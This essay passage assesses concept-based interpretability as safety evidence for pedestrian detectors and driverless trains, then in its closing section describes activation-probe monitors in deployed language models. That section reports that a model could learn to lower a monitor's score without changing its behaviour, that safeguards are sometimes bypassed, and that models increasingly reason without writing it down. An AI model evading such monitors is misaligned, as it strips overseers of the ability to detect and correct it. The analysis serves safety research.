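The project's detector worked on single frames, as do most concept methods for images. Lee and colleagues consider this a serious gap for driving, because telling a real pedestrian from one pictured in an advertisement on a truck may require information about movement. They found very little research on concepts in video or in data from other sensors. Many concept methods also rely on activation maps that keep the image's layout. It is less clear how to apply these methods to vision transformers, a newer type of network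 that does not tie its units to fixed positions.

### A pedestrian detector built from body parts

Feifel, Bonarens and Köster asked in 2021 whether built-in interpretability makes pedestrian detectors safer, in a paper titled *Reevaluating the safety impact of inherent interpretability on deep neural networks for pedestrian detection*. As Feifel's dissertation describes it, their detector learns four prototypes, each a list of 256 numbers, and compares them with the features it has computed at every position of the image. The comparison is a squared distance:

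*d = Σ (zₖ − xₖ)²*

Here *z* holds the features at one position and *x* is a prototype. If *z* is close enough to a prototype, the detector places the centre of a pedestrian at that position. If *z* and *x* each had two numbers instead of 256, features of (0.6, 0.7) and a prototype of (0.5, 0.9) would give a distance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The design restores some of the traceability that safety engineers lose with neural networks. Feifel and colleagues wrote requirements such as "confidence scores shall be derived from interpretable reasoning" and linked each one to the source code that implements it. These links help show that the detector compares features with prototypes. But training determines what a prototype stands for, so links to the source code don't establish condition 1.

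The dissertation's later detector uses labelled body parts instead. Each body part has a concept vector, and the training loss pulls the features of that part towards its vector and pushes other features away. One can measure how well this worked with the silhouette coefficient, a standard score for clusters:

*s = (b − a) / max(a, b)*

For a given point, *a* is the average distance to points in its own cluster and *b* is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the score is 0.75, and if *a* rises to 3, the score drops to 0.25. A high score means the detector keeps "arm" well apart from "leg". The score would be just as high if the "arm" cluster also contained branches, as long as the branches lay close to the arms and the calculation used the network's own labels.

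Feifel trained this detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted successfully to real streets. He credits the orderly arrangement of the features with improving generalisation. If he is right, this benefits safety, but the benefit may come from the clustering rather than from people's ability to interpret the clusters. A detector with equally tight but unnamed clusters might do as well.

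Feifel treats the lack of interpretability as a functional insufficiency, like a lack of robustness. This seems to stretch the term. Under ISO 21448, an insufficiency and a triggering condition together cause a failure, but a lack of interpretability doesn't cause a detector to miss a pedestrian. Feifel's own justification, that engineers can't remove the cause of an error they don't understand, is more modest and more convincing.

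Interpretability is one of several branches supporting his claim that pedestrian detection is acceptably safe to operate. Other branches rest on the detector's ability to transfer from synthetic to real images and on test results for the pedestrians who matter most, whom he identifies using braking distances. He leaves robustness and uncertainty open.

### Trains

Railways have even less guidance to work with. Thomas and Conrad note that the rail software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but does not say how to certify it. They describe safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless trains, whose safety argument rests on five pillars:

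- processes tailored to perception
- unconventional forms of redundancy
- enough understanding of what causes the system's behaviour
- tests with real and simulated data
- monitoring during operation

Concept heads would belong to the third pillar. For this pillar, Thomas and Conrad suggest that engineers divide the operating environment into very small pieces, such as "person on the track beside a platform, in rain", and specify the required behaviour for each. The engineers would then use explanation methods to find the parts of the network that help to meet each requirement. This might partly restore the link between a requirement and what implements it. However, the proposal has no results to support it, and the ablation experiments suggest that many units would contribute to each requirement and that each unit would contribute to several.

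Thomas and Conrad also expect little from any single network, however well documented. They think all network-level measures together might reach roughly the lowest safety integrity level. Anything more has to come from the architecture, such as a conventional component that checks the network's output, or a comparison with maps. Better concept evidence would therefore strengthen a part of the safety argument that they do not expect to provide most of the assurance.

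The safe.trAIn project considers a 1% chance of failing when needed to be an appropriate target. At that level, testing is a good alternative to inspecting the network's internals. The calculation for planted faults applies here too, so 299 detections without a miss would be enough if the obstacles were a random sample of those that trains meet. Such a sample is hard to draw because dangerous obstacles are rare and varied. Human drivers are a weak benchmark, since in one analysis that Thomas and Conrad cite, they could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility.

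All the arguments described so far are templates or research demonstrations. No public safety case for a car, train or aircraft in service appears to rest on a concept head. This is limited evidence about what companies do, because manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, and a published one might use another name for the technique.

### A score needs a link to the hazard

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) argue in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* that a performance score supports a safety claim only if someone has shown how the two are connected. They discuss the IoU of bounding boxes, not of concept masks, but the same objection would apply to even an excellent concept head.

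Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 10 pixels wide and 20 high. One detector draws a box of 8 by 20 pixels inside it, so the IoU is 160/200, or 0.8. Another draws a box of 20 by 25 pixels around it, for an IoU of 200/500, or 0.4. If the car treats everything outside the detected box as free road and keeps no margin, the first box can lead to a collision and the second cannot, even though the first has twice the IoU.

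Cheng and colleagues therefore count a detection as safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. To achieve this, they look up how much each box in the training data would have to grow to cover its label, and then enlarge every box by the largest factor they found. (This ignores needless braking.) They first supported this measure with a short argument:

- The training data faithfully represent the car's operating environment.
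- On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.
- Therefore, in operation, the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians.

Cheng and colleagues translated this seemingly complete argument into logic, but their attempt to prove it with a theorem prover failed. They had to add the premises that the labels contain the actual pedestrians and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. The premise about labels is a substantive claim that careless annotators could make false. The proof then succeeded only because they read the argument's first line extremely strongly, as saying that whatever holds on the training data also holds on the road.

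One can do the same for the arm head. Say the goal is that the detector reports every pedestrian who is hidden except for an arm. Three premises would be enough, if they held throughout the operating environment:

1. Annotators would mark every such arm.
2. The head activates on every arm that annotators would mark.
3. Wherever the head activates, the detector reports a person.

Set IoU establishes none of these, and it can go up when a head misses a distant arm. Recall on images of partly hidden people would be much better evidence for the second premise.

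An engineer who has images with labeled arms can check directly whether the detector reports a person there, without a concept head. The head is useful for this purpose only where such labels don't exist, for instance in a monitor on the road or in a formal proof.

### Concept evidence as one strand

Defenders of concept evidence can reply that it was meant to support only part of the claim. In *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (2020), a paper from KI Absicherung, Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues argue that a safety case needs diverse evidence because neural networks have four weaknesses: their black-box nature, ordinary performance problems, incorrect internal logic and instability. Test results mainly address performance, and robustness checks address instability. Concept heads are one of the few ways to get evidence about internal logic.

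This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses concept heads for proving too little, but it does not answer Cheng and colleagues, because adding strands of evidence cannot supply a missing step in the argument. Some engineers combine their confidence in separate pieces of evidence into a single figure for the top claim. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure of each of two premises and reports 98% for the top claim. If that claim also depends on accurate labels, which nobody listed as a premise, and there is only a 70% chance that the labels are accurate enough, her confidence in the claim should be no higher than 70%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the combined figure is at best an upper limit.

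Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to build the missing link with probabilities. They consider it neither necessary nor realistic to prove that a network never fails, since every application has some acceptable level of risk. Instead, they estimate how likely the network is to misclassify a random input from actual use. Roughly, one divides the inputs into groups, multiplies each group's share of real use by the failure rate in that group, and adds up the results. For a pedestrian detector, with invented numbers:

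| Situation | Share of encounters | Missed | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the person visible | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| Only an arm visible | 0.1% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Total | | | 0.14% |

Concept evidence counts in this scheme only if it changes one of the numbers. A rule compliance of 99% does not correspond to any entry in the table. But the engineer could use an arm head to search unlabelled recordings for scenes in which only an arm is visible, which would help to estimate how common these scenes are and to collect more of them for testing. A separate limb detector could do that too, but this is a more definite contribution than a general claim that the network "uses the right concepts".

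### Monitors inside language models

Companies that develop language models mostly avoid these difficulties because they use heads for a simpler task. Their heads, called activation probes, read a model's activations while it runs and flag signs of things like a request for help with a cyberattack. Google has added such probes to its deployed Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Anthropic developed one for Claude, and OpenAI uses them to monitor its internal traffic.

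A head takes little compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations. Developers use it as a first filter and pass the exchanges it flags to a slower, more accurate model. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and the head flags 95 of those and 2% of the rest. The slower model then has to process only about 20,100 exchanges. But the five harmful exchanges that the head missed never reach it, so the whole system can catch at most 95 of the 100.

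*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, compares the Anthropic and Google systems. Anthropic's head targets chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. It reads all layers of the model and classifies requests together with answers. Google's targets cyberattacks, a harder problem according to the review, and reads a single middle layer and only the input. Known ways around safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method Google tried.

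*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's design in detail. A linear head on Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly as robust against attacks as separate classifiers made by fine-tuning smaller language models. Its mistakes also tended to overlap less with those of the separate classifiers than those classifiers' mistakes did with each other, which is a good reason to combine the two types. Doing so improved robustness and reduced cost. The head needed additional techniques to work well, including smoothing of its scores.

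OpenAI applies heads to misalignment, meaning a model's own unwanted behaviour, as well as to misuse by people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, from the bottom up: activation probes, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond. The LessWrong post *Rogue AI Agents* reports that the heads check every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases for its models, but its overview *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents monitoring as one safeguard alongside alignment training, isolated test environments and filters that block harmful output.

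A monitor of this kind requires only that condition 1 hold for the inputs it receives. The model's answer doesn't have to depend on the direction that the head reads. Even a head that partly relies on phrasing can be useful as long as harmful requests keep that phrasing, and a false alarm usually requires no more than a second check.

Condition 1 is hard to meet even on its own. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents a head that enforces one fixed policy for one particular model. Another language model supplies the labels, and passages without a label are excluded from both training and evaluation. The head's measured accuracy is therefore its agreement with the labeling model on the labeled passages. It is an open question whether the method transfers to other deployed systems or would withstand a model that tries to evade it.

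Evasion is a particular concern if developers use a head's scores as a training signal, because the model could learn to lower the score without changing its behaviour. The traffic-sign experiments showed a milder version of this risk. Retraining left the "STOP" head nearly useless, even though the retraining was not meant to fool it.

Interest in reading activations is growing partly because other monitoring methods are getting weaker. Developers typically have one AI agent check another's actions and written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties this relies on are weakening. For example, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

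Lindsey's team at Anthropic has therefore moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

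A concept head answers one question chosen in advance, whereas a translation from these tools could mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. That might help catch the kind of planted faults that fixed lists missed. But a fluent sentence about a model's activity can be wrong, just as a unit's label can, and checking it is harder than counting a head's errors. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring techniques in general that many are new and their limits are "poorly understood".

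*Rogue AI Agents* raises the missing-link objection for language models, arguing that making something inside a model interpretable does not show that this improves safety more than simpler checks on behaviour would. Developers can test whether it does by running the same attacks against a monitor with and without its concept head. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports roughly this kind of comparison, and the head helped. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for a car or a train, which would count missed pedestrians or obstacles with and without the concept evidence.
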